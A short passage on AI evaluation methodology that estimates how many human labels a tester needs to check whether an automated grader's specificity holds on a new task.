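If error rates can differ this much between two models on the same biology questions, a tester has little reason to assume that rates from logic puzzles will hold for essays or advice. Measuring them again takes many human labels. With 200 wrong responses from the new task, the tester would usually detect a drop in specificity from 0.8 to 0.7, because the standard error at 0.7 is about three points. But if 53% of the responses are right, finding 200 wrong ones takes about 430 human labels, which would already give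 the true pass rate to within about five points.
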